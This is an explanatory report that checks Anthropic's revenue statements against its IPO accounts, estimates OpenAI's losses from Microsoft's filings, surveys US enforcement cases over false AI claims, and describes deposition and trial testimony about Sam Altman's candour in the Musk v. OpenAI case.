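Zitron anticipated the objection that Rao's figure might not run up to March, and replied that Anthropic's numbers would be inconsistent even then. But his own sum for 2025 was well below $5 billion, so if Rao's figure stopped in December, the comparison no longer suggested that the run rates were inflated. He also rejected the idea that "exceeding" could mean a much larger number, because a company with revenue above $5.5 billion would surely have told the court so. In May, when the press reported first-quarter revenue of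 $4.8 billion, Zitron (2026), in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, argued that this would mean Anthropic had earned over 90% of its lifetime revenue in three months. The only other explanation he could see was that Rao had understated revenue to a judge by more than $4 billion, which he found very hard to believe.

### What the accounts show

Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion, as Sacra reports from the S-1. Revenue in 2024 was about a twelfth of that, or roughly $380 million, which brings the total for the two years to about $4.97 billion. To pass $5 billion by December 2025, Anthropic needed only about $15 million to $50 million of revenue in 2023, the year it launched Claude in March. The range depends on how the "twelfth" was rounded.

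This closely fits the Breakingviews explanation. The source was anonymous and had an obvious reason to defend the company, but a made-up cut-off date would probably not have matched so closely. The annual figures are also audited, unlike anything else in the dispute.

The accounts also show that Zitron was wrong about 2025. The real figure was 26% higher than his sum, and slightly higher than the $4.5 billion he had called impossible. His method was bound to undercount because he assumed revenue stayed flat between announcements, when the company's sales were rising almost every week.

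A better way to test the run rates is to compare them with the accounts one period at a time. If a company's sales rise steadily, its revenue for a quarter should fall between one-fourth of the run rate at the start and one-fourth of the run rate at the end. The table makes this comparison with the run rates that flyingpenguin, Willison and Sacra collected. The half-year figure for 2025 comes from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

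| Period | Run rate near the start and end | Revenue this implies | Revenue in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | $1bn, $4bn | $0.5bn to $2.0bn | $1.16bn |
| July to September 2025 | $4bn, $7bn | $1.0bn to $1.75bn | about $1.4bn |
| October to December 2025 | $7bn, $9bn | $1.75bn to $2.25bn | $2.04bn |
| January to March 2026 | $9bn, $30bn | $2.25bn to $7.5bn | $4.73bn |
| April to June 2026 | $30bn, $65bn | $7.5bn to $16.25bn | $11.56bn |
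| July to September 2026 | $65bn, $80bn | $16.25bn to $20bn | $16.96bn |

Revenue falls inside the range every time. The test is loose, because the dates do not line up exactly and the last two run rates are Sacra's estimates. When growth is very fast, as in early 2026, the range is also too wide to catch a modest exaggeration. But the test is good enough to reject flyingpenguin's claim for late 2025. If those run rates had been a third too high, fourth-quarter revenue could not have exceeded about $1.7 billion, but it was $2.04 billion.

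Press leaks about Anthropic's revenue were also fairly accurate. Kwok's *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story* gave revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and a company forecast of $10.9 billion for the second. The accounts show $4.731 billion and $11.555 billion.

### Revenue up to 9 March

How much had Anthropic really earned by the day Rao signed? The accounts do not give revenue by day, but they narrow it down.

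The first quarter had 90 days, and 68 of them had passed by the end of 9 March. If Anthropic had earned its $4.731 billion at an even pace, about $3.6 billion would have come in by then. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because sales were climbing throughout the quarter.

Working backwards from the end of the quarter gives a low estimate. On 6 April Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion. The preceding 28 days began on about 10 March, so they cover almost exactly the missing part of the quarter. At that rate, the last 22 days of March would have brought in about $1.8 billion (22 ÷ 365 × $30 billion), leaving $2.9 billion for the period up to 9 March.

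Adding the $4.97 billion from 2024 and 2025 gives lifetime revenue of $7.9 billion to $8.5 billion, plus the small amount from 2023. The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range.

So Rao's sworn statement that Anthropic's revenue exceeded $5 billion was true, but the actual figure was about $3 billion higher. Zitron had come close to the right explanation in May and rejected it. He and flyingpenguin both assumed that a finance chief trying to impress a court would use the largest number available. But in this passage Rao was explaining why Anthropic depended on investors, and a lower revenue figure suited that argument. He may also have used the last year for which the books were closed.

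The wording is still hard to defend. A judge would naturally take "to date" to mean the date on the declaration. A reader who did that, and also took "exceeding" to mean "slightly more than", would have underestimated Anthropic's revenue by more than a third. Adding "through December 2025" would have prevented most of the dispute. Anthropic could also have published the period and the accounting basis itself, but its reported explanation came from an unnamed person speaking to a columnist.

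### Recovering a missing quarter

The version of the S-1 published on 26 October had no full accounts for July to September 2026, and reportedly gave that quarter's revenue only as a multiple of an earlier quarter's. Mowshowitz pointed out that readers could still work out the results. He put revenue for the quarter 45% above the second quarter's. Multiplying second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion by 1.45 gives just under $16.8 billion, which matches the figure he cited from Bloomberg.

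A week later, the first amendment gave the actual figure of $16.956 billion, so the estimate was about 1% too low. Growth had been closer to 47%.

Readers could then check the new figure in two ways. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, and subtracting revenue for the first two quarters leaves $16.9 billion. Anthropic also disclosed that third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times what it spent on computing and infrastructure. Sacra puts that spending at $9.863 billion, and multiplying the two gives $16.96 billion. These checks can catch a misprint or a reporter's error, but they cannot show that the sales were real, because all the numbers come from Anthropic.

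### Gross or net

Two companies' revenue figures can be hard to compare even when both are accurate. Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud platforms instead of directly from Anthropic. Suppose a customer pays the platform $100 and the platform keeps $20. Anthropic could book $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses (gross booking), or only the $80 it receives (net booking). Its profit is the same either way, but gross booking makes its reported revenue 25% larger.

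US accounting rules determine which method the company must use, even if the other is more flattering. A seller that controls the service before the customer gets it is the "principal" and books the full price. A seller that only arranges for someone else to provide the service is an "agent" and books its fee. To tell which applies, accountants look at who is responsible for delivering the service, who sets the price and who bears the loss if nobody buys. Cloud sales of AI models can be hard to classify because the developer builds the model, but the platform may run it on its own servers, bill the customer and handle complaints.

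Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that the SEC's review and large investors' questions would focus on this classification. If a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue had come through platforms that kept 20%, and Anthropic had booked those sales gross, switching to net would cut the year's revenue by about $306 million, or nearly 7%. Those proportions are invented, but they show why a reader should find the revenue-recognition note in the accounts before ranking Anthropic against a rival.

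A change of method also matters when someone compares a run rate with GAAP revenue. The reported formula multiplies "sales", but it is unclear whether that includes the platforms' share. If a company used gross sales for its run rate and net sales in its accounts, the run rate would look inflated even if growth had stopped. The table above makes a large gap of this kind unlikely at Anthropic, at least in late 2025, but a gap of a few per cent could easily go unnoticed.

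### Reading a partner's filings

OpenAI has not published accounts, so outsiders cannot test its figures this way, but they can look at the filings of listed companies that do business with it or own part of it.

Sometimes a partner discloses a contract directly. Cape Fear Advisors used this method on Anthropic, then still private, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. SpaceX's prospectus showed that its $1.25-billion-a-month contract with Anthropic ran to May 2029 and that either side could cancel on ninety days' notice. The full term would be worth roughly $45 billion, but because of the cancellation clause, Anthropic was firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at a time.

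Zitron also found in the same prospectus that Anthropic was paying a reduced fee in May and June, which he thought would make its second-quarter results look better. He made mistakes on revenue, but he had a point about costs. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to nearly $9.9 billion in the third, and that it returned to an operating loss. The end of the discount explains only part of the increase, since Anthropic had also bought a lot of expensive short-term capacity.

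This method can miss large deals. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave, a listed company that rents out AI chips, had announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic in a press release but not in any of its SEC filings. The deal was reportedly worth $6.8 billion. In another arrangement, a separate entity bought Google's chips and leased them to Anthropic, and the details were scattered across four other companies' filings.

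Outsiders can make a rougher calculation for OpenAI from Microsoft's filings. Microsoft owns a large minority stake and uses the "equity method", under which an investor with significant influence over a company records its share of that company's profit or loss. In its 10-Q for the quarter that ended on 30 September 2025, Microsoft reported that its investment in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. Dividing that charge by Microsoft's share gives an estimate of OpenAI's loss for the quarter.

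It is hard to know which share to use. Microsoft held about 27% after OpenAI restructured in late October 2025, but the quarter had already ended. Its earlier stake was about 32.5%, before allowing for OpenAI's latest funding rounds. Press reports had long put its share of OpenAI's profits at 49%. The estimate must also account for tax, because the $3.1 billion was the effect on Microsoft's after-tax profit. At the 21% federal rate, the charge before tax would have been about $3.9 billion.

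| Assumed share | OpenAI's quarterly loss, from the $3.1bn charge | OpenAI's quarterly loss, from about $3.9bn before tax |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | $11.5bn | $14.5bn |
| 32.5% | $9.5bn | $12.1bn |
| 49% | $6.3bn | $8.0bn |

The 49% row is probably the least realistic, and leaving it out gives a range of roughly $9.5 billion to $14.5 billion. That range is too wide for investors to learn much about OpenAI's prospects, but it does show that the company was losing billions of dollars a quarter.

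A net loss can also include large non-cash accounting charges, as Anthropic's did, so it is a poor guide to how fast OpenAI was spending money. For comparison, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report by *The Information*, a technology news site, that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around minus 122%, which implies an operating loss of about $7 billion. That figure covers a different quarter and uses a different measure, so it neither confirms nor refutes the Microsoft estimate.

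The calculation can also fail completely. For October to December 2025, the quarter of the restructuring, Microsoft reported a net gain of $7.6 billion from OpenAI, mainly because the deal changed the accounting value of its stake. Dividing that gain by 27% would suggest that OpenAI made a $28 billion profit in three months.

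## Penalties for false claims about AI

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about the use or abilities of AI. Since 2024, US authorities have regularly brought cases over it, mostly against small companies. In the best-known cases, a company said AI was doing a job when people were doing it. There is no known case of the SEC or investors challenging what a leading developer said about its models' abilities or safety.

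### What the accuser must prove

Every case requires a statement of fact that was false or misleading when the company made it. "Our software handles 95% of orders" is a statement of fact because somebody could have counted the orders. The fact must also be material, which is usually easy to show if the AI was the main reason to invest. The other requirements depend on who brings the case.

| Who brings the case | State of mind they must prove | Must they prove that someone relied on the claim and lost money? |
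|---|---|---|
| The SEC, under Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act | Carelessness is enough | No |
| The SEC, under Rule 10b-5 | Knowledge or recklessness | No |
| Federal prosecutors | Intent to defraud, beyond reasonable doubt | No |
| Investors, under Rule 10b-5 | Knowledge or recklessness | Yes, both |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over deceptive marketing | None, if the claim was likely to mislead customers | No |

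Courts usually presume that investors in a listed company relied on its public statements, because the share price reflects those statements. Investors in a private company have to show that they relied on the claim. Both groups must also show that the false claim caused their loss, which is difficult if the whole market was falling at the time.

Investors who sue often face the most difficulty at the start, because since 1995 their complaint has had to include specific facts that strongly suggest the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. They normally cannot use discovery to find those facts, because it starts only after a judge lets the case proceed. In 2025 investors sued Tempus, a medical AI company, after a short seller (an investor betting that the shares would fall) accused it of overstating its AI and its contracts. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing*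 (2026) reports that the lead plaintiff dropped the case within five months because it lacked enough information to meet this standard.

### Why vague praise and honest opinions escape

Courts call boasts "puffery" when they are too vague for investors to rely on. In a case about Tesla's self-driving technology, a federal court treated words such as "superhuman" as mere corporate optimism, according to the Daily Journal. The court also treated projected launch dates as forecasts under the safe harbour. Defence lawyers writing in Law360 consider puffery a particularly good defence for claims about AI capabilities, since these tend to be aspirations, but they warn that it won't protect a boast with hard numbers.

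Sincere opinions have similar protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A developer that writes "We believe this model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon" is probably safe if it tested the model and honestly reached this view. The statement is much riskier if the company's testers concluded the opposite, or if nobody tested the model.

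The puffery defence has limits outside federal securities law too. In spring 2026 Kathaleen McCormick, the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled partly in favour of the plaintiff in a fraud case about AI. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) interprets her decision to mean that a company can be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product.

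### The SEC's first cases

In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed that it used clients' data to train AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia did not have this technology, and the firm paid $225,000. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and misrepresenting its "expert AI-driven forecasts". Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

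Velikodny (2026) notes in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* that Delphia admitted during an SEC examination that it had not developed the capability. The SEC can routinely examine registered investment advisers, but it has no similar power to inspect an AI laboratory to check whether a model works.

Presto Automation, a listed restaurant technology company, sold a system called Presto Voice that took orders at drive-throughs. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes several deceptions. Until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on another company's speech recognition, which Presto called "our technology". Presto then introduced its own version and told investors in five registration statements that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. But this version needed workers in countries including the Philippines and India to enter every order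 it handled. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

Presto also reported that the system completed at least 95% of orders without "intervention". It counted only intervention by restaurant staff, not by its own workers overseas. In January 2023 an executive objected internally that the company was giving investors this kind of figure when the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

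The SEC charged Presto under Section 17(a)(2), so it did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive investors. It ordered Presto to stop violating the law but imposed no fine, after considering the company's poor finances, its cooperation and the corrections it had made. By then Presto had lost its Nasdaq listing.

Velikodny wants the SEC to be much tougher, for example by automatically treating unsubstantiated AI claims as material and requiring audit trails for algorithms. He also says the SEC already treats AI disclosures as automatically material in many contexts, but the Presto order suggests otherwise. In that order, the SEC gave evidence of materiality by citing a stock analyst who had not known how much work humans were doing and would have considered it material to his or her rating.

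### Albert Saniger and Nate

The case against Albert Saniger is an important test of how the law applies to private AI companies. He founded Nate, whose shopping app was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC accused him of lying to investors about the app's use of AI. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, he claimed that Nate could operate "without human intervention" except in unusual cases, although its actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre allegedly completed the purchases by hand.

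Venture capital firms investigated Nate before investing, but prosecutors say that Saniger restricted their access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. The SEC also alleged that he had engineers stand by during demonstrations to complete the test purchases (Leiva, Kernisky and Magee, 2025, *SEC and DOJ Warm Up to Enforcement over AI Washing*). Nate had raised more than $42 million by the time a news report in June 2022 questioned its technology. It could not raise any more and dissolved in January 2023.

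Saniger pleaded not guilty and is free on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, as MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported. The SEC did not serve him with its complaint there until May 2026. On 23 June a judge paused the SEC's case at the government's request, according to the American Bar Association. The criminal case continued and appears to be still awaiting trial, with pretrial motions due in September and a status conference set for 5 November. Each of the two criminal charges carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

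Nate never listed its shares or published an S-1. The government's case is based on what Saniger told investors in pitch materials, demonstrations and private conversations. If courts accept the government's theory, it would also apply to what OpenAI tells investors in its current funding round, even though the public cannot see those statements.

The theory is older than the AI cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's review of these cases, compares Nate with Theranos, a private blood-testing company that raised more than $700 million on false claims about its analyser. It also describes Nikola, which filmed a prototype vehicle rolling down a slope as if it were driving. Nikola paid $125 million to settle with the SEC, far more than any penalty in the SEC cases described above. Almost all the AI cases have settled without the companies admitting anything, so courts have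 had few chances to decide how far the law reaches. Quinn Emanuel considers Saniger's the first AI disclosure case to head towards trial.

Kubient, an advertising technology company, told investors in its IPO that its AI had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that no real data supported this claim. In a related case, Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty to charges that included false accounting and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

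### False advertising

The FTC, which protects customers rather than investors, has been more active than the SEC. It announced a group of cases called "Operation AI Comply" in September 2024 and brought more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, according to Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026). She notes that many of the recent cases involve claims made to other businesses, which would matter to AI developers because many of their customers are companies. The FTC has also charged suppliers that gave sellers misleading marketing materials.

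These judgments can be much larger than the SEC's penalties. In March 2026 Air AI and its principals agreed to an $18 million judgment over claims that its "conversational AI" and other products would make small businesses a lot of money. Growth Cave had advertised software that would automate "nearly 100%" of the work of running an online course, but users had to upload advertisements and type in messages themselves. The American Bar Association puts the judgments in that case at $48.6 million, but the defendants do not have to pay part of that because they cannot afford it.

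The defendants in these two cases were selling business opportunities, and the AI claims were only part of the deception. A case more relevant to AI developers is the FTC's November 2024 complaint against Evolv, a listed maker of AI security scanners. *US enforcement agencies intensify scrutiny of AI washing* (Global Investigations Review, 2025) covers this case. Evolv's scanners did use AI, but the FTC objected to the company's claims about how well they could detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. Evolv settled without a fine, but had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The case shows that a regulator can challenge performance claims about a real AI product, including one that people rely on for safety.

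### What happens when investors sue

Investors filed 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and seven in 2023, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). The 2026 suits accounted for 13% of the main group of new securities class actions but 73% of the stock market losses associated with all new suits.

Not all of these suits are about AI washing. Cornerstone Research counts any suit related to AI, and five of the 15 involved data centres. Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) identified AI washing as one of three themes in AI-related complaints, another being failure to disclose the risks of AI.

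Filing a suit is much easier than winning one. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, examined nine rulings on whether AI-related suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025 could proceed. In all nine, judges dismissed at least part of the suit, though some claims survived.

Investors accused GigaCloud, an e-commerce company, of misleading them about activity on its marketplace and about its use of AI. In January 2025, a judge in New York dismissed the marketplace claims but let the AI claims proceed, Mondaq reported. Evidence can settle whether a company uses AI at all.

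GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, won complete dismissal of a lawsuit in which investors accused it of exaggerating how well its AI features worked, the demand for them and how much money they would bring in. The features existed, and the American Bar Association suggests that general statements about them are hard to challenge when they are technically accurate. A company therefore runs a much greater risk by inventing an AI feature than by being too enthusiastic about a real one.

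### Why leading developers have escaped so far

Apple is the largest company to face a suit of this kind over its own AI product. In June 2024 it previewed an improved Siri, then used the new features to promote the iPhone 16. According to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026), Apple was still working on those features in February 2026, when it asked a judge to dismiss a shareholder suit accusing it of overstating what Siri could do.

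Another investor suit concerns OpenAI's finances rather than its models. In July a Michigan pension fund sued Oracle for allegedly hiding doubts about whether OpenAI could pay for the two companies' $300 billion deal, as reported in The Next Web's *Investors sue Oracle, say it hid how shaky the OpenAI deal was* (2026).

State lawsuits have dealt more directly with safety. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, according to investingLive (2026). Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports the state's claim that Altman personally overruled safety staff to launch a model before Google's. California sued in November over OpenAI's safeguards. The states allege harm to the public and do not seek to recover investors' losses.

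The lack of investor cases has several likely causes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private until 2026, and their backers mostly saw their shares rise in value, so they had no losses to sue over. The companies' models also clearly work, and customers would notice within hours if people were secretly writing Claude's answers.

A lie about what a company did before releasing a model would be much harder to detect. Now that Anthropic is listed, investors could sue if it falsely stated in a system card that it had run a particular test and its shares fell when the truth came out. They would still have to prove that the statement was material and that the company made it recklessly or knowingly. A statement that the model was "our safest yet" would probably be puffery, which is too vague to sue over.

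Defenders of the current system can reply that a lack of cases may be a sign of success, because the law works mainly by making companies careful. Lawyers do encourage such care. Fleischaker, for example, advises companies to check their websites, pitch decks and earnings-call scripts against evidence of what their technology does. Presto also corrected its public filings between October and December 2023, more than a year before the SEC issued its order.

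But the general threat of liability was not enough to make Presto correct its claims. Its executives had been discussing the problem internally since October 2022, and the company corrected nothing until it learned that the SEC was investigating.

Liability can also make companies vaguer instead of more honest. A judge did not hold Tesla liable for the word "superhuman," but Presto's 95% figure became evidence against the company. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell a client to leave out the number, the part of the claim that outsiders could have checked.

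## Sworn testimony and the Musk v. OpenAI trial

Witnesses under oath are supposed to answer questions about awkward facts that a company can leave out of its marketing. Most of the people who had run OpenAI in 2023 gave sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The Ringer (2026) reported that more than 20 witnesses testified over three weeks. Much of the evidence came from depositions taken months earlier.

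### How a deposition works

In a US federal lawsuit, each side can question almost anyone who may know something relevant in a deposition, including people who aren't being sued. A side needs the judge's permission to take more than ten depositions, according to Florida Justice's guide to the governing rule, *Fed. R. Civ. P. 30*. Each deposition is normally limited to seven hours on a single day.

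Lawyers first collect documents through discovery, then show them to the witness one at a time. A witness can hardly disown a memo he wrote, though he can say he has forgotten a conversation. In October 2025 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, about a 52-page memo he had written to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023 about Sam Altman, the chief executive. Molo read out the memo's opening accusation, that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", and asked if that had been Sutskever's view. "Correct," Sutskever replied, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

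A party can also depose a company. The party lists the topics, and the company must send someone to answer on its behalf. The rule, as quoted in Crushendo's *Rule 30*, requires this person to testify about information "known or reasonably available" to the organisation, even if they weren't present for the events. In practice, the witness has to read files and talk to colleagues beforehand.

In 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm whose investors would receive only a "capped return". OpenAI's designated witness later testified that the cap was "north of $250 billion", and that investors had to receive that amount before the nonprofit got a share of what remained. The announcement was accurate, but a cap that high hardly limits investors' returns. The witness also said that OpenAI had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Judge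 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited this testimony in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw.

A witness's lawyer can object to a question in a deposition, but the witness usually still has to answer. The rule, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 30*, lets a lawyer block an answer only to protect a privilege, to enforce a limit the court has already set, or to ask the judge to stop an abusive deposition. The most important privilege covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide a failed safety test just by emailing the results to its lawyer.

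Lawyers often stretch these limits. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to say what his OpenAI shares were worth, saying his finances were private. Privacy is not on the rule's list, and Molo protested that a witness's stake in a defendant is obviously relevant to bias. At one point the lawyers talked over each other so much that the court reporter refused to continue. Sutskever gave the figure at trial seven months later. It was about $7 billion, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*.

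### Perjury, and how testimony becomes public

Knowingly lying under oath about something that matters to the case is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. But prosecutors rarely charge anyone over testimony in a civil lawsuit. They would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the witness knew the answer was false, and "I don't remember" is very hard to disprove.

A misleading answer can also be legal if it is literally true. In 1973 the Supreme Court overturned the perjury conviction of Samuel Bronston, a film producer. A lawyer had asked him whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and Bronston replied that his company had once had one, without mentioning that he'd had one too. The Court held that the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question. A written declaration, such as Krishna Rao's on Anthropic's revenue, is riskier for readers because nobody is there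 to ask follow-up questions.

A witness who gives a misleading answer in a deposition probably has more to fear from the other side's lawyers than from prosecutors. If he changes his story at trial, those lawyers can play the earlier answer to the jury.

Depositions start out private. The parties usually agree on a protective order, and Sutskever's lawyers marked his whole deposition "highly confidential" from the start. Testimony becomes public when one side attaches excerpts to a motion and the judge declines to seal them, or when lawyers play it in court. In early 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in Musk's case, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Sutskever and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

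Even then, outsiders saw only part of the evidence. The public transcript of Sutskever's deposition includes about 30 of roughly 350 pages. In January, Gonzalez Rogers let the parties keep many documents sealed because they were irrelevant to the motions before her, but said she would reconsider if any became trial exhibits.

The trial was open, and the court streamed live audio from 4 May, the start of the second week. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* notice banned anyone from recording it, so most people depended on reporters' notes, which sometimes conflicted. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman was "creating chaos". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* applies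 the same words to Musk. The Standard's version fits the rest of her testimony much better.

### What Musk wanted

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued in August 2024, arguing that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. His main claims at trial were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means using a donation for something other than its agreed purpose. He also accused Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, of knowingly helping with the breach.

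Musk asked for tens of billions of dollars, the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's October 2025 conversion into a for-profit company. The damages would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's expert attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's financial and non-financial contributions. The judge allowed this estimate into the trial, but she ruled only on the expert's method, not on whether he was right.

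OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It said Musk knew about its plans and sued because he had failed to get control of the company and now owned a competitor, xAI.

Before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers limited what jurors could hear about OpenAI's own investigation of Altman's brief removal in November 2023. OpenAI had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and announced in a March 2024 press release that the firm had traced the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed witnesses to mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not to describe an independent investigation by a prominent firm. The judge also saw no basis for admitting the press release.

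She also excluded the California and Delaware attorneys general's decisions not to object to OpenAI's conversion, a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's removal, and a former executive's posts about why he had left OpenAI. In most of these rulings, she was concerned that jurors would rely on statements by people whom nobody could cross-examine. A company's summary of an investigation it paid for can shape press coverage for years without anyone being cross-examined about it.

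### Altman's removal in 2023

When OpenAI's board fired Altman, it told the public only that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. The board's phrase was vague, and the company did not publish the evidence for it.

Murati gave the most specific example under oath. In a video deposition played in court on 6 May, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked if Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

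This supports what the board said in 2023. It also complicates OpenAI's later claim that product safety had nothing to do with the firing, although both could be true if the directors were more worried about Altman's honesty than about this model.

The evidence for Murati's account is mixed. She heard Altman's statement herself, but whether it was false depends on what the lawyers had actually decided. In a memo heading, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, in what appears to be the same episode, involving the model GPT-4 Turbo. The screenshots in the memo all came from Murati. Sutskever testified that he had never spoken to Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. The memo and screenshots therefore document the accusation, but the memo does not independently confirm Murati's account.

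Murati called her complaints "completely management related" and did not present them as safety concerns, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. An older document gives her wider criticism some support. In September 2022, more than a year before the firing, she wrote a list of complaints that she apparently shared with Altman. She wrote that constant panic was creating "chaos and churn" and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly.

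Murati's testimony is hard to reconcile with her public behavior. She was the first person to sign the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. The trial exhibits included 78 texts between her and Altman over 14 hours that weekend, and one text in which she told a Microsoft executive that they were close to getting the board to resign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, complained that Murati would not tell her staff how much her own concerns had influenced the decision. Employees who signed the letter after seeing Murati's name on it could not have known that she had supplied much of the case against Altman.

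### What Sutskever knew first-hand

Sutskever testified in person on 11 May that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He gave a slightly different impression in his deposition, where he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but wouldn't call it planning, because it had not seemed feasible until the board's membership changed. He wrote the memo after one or more of the independent directors asked him for screenshots. He sent it in a form that would disappear because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear".

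The memo shows that the board had received detailed written accusations before it acted, which outsiders could not have known from the board's one-sentence explanation. But it does not prove that the accusations were true. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever for the source of each accusation. He had written that Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He got this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap. When asked why he had not spoken to several other people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

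Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the board's process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had regretted his part in the firing long before the trial, and had joined the employees' petition within days. He owned about $7 billion of OpenAI stock and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. These were strong reasons not to harm the company, so it would be wrong to dismiss him as a hostile former employee.

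In her testimony, Toner put less weight on any single incident. Click2Houston (2026) quotes her as saying that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was part of this pattern. Toner had direct knowledge of what the board believed and why it acted, but she relied heavily on Sutskever and Murati for what happened among the executives, so the three witnesses' accounts of the pattern are not three separate sources.

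Sutskever also testified in the deposition about Anthropic, which was not part of the case. He said that on the weekend after the firing, OpenAI's directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, and said that Toner seemed the most supportive director, while he himself was very unhappy about the idea. His testimony confirmed the outline of press reports from 2023, but he did not know which side had made the first approach, and he cited no document.

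### Altman's defence

Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations, blamed the trouble with the directors on "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive them. Musk's lawyers read him criticism from Murati, Sutskever and Toner, along with complaints from earlier in his career, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

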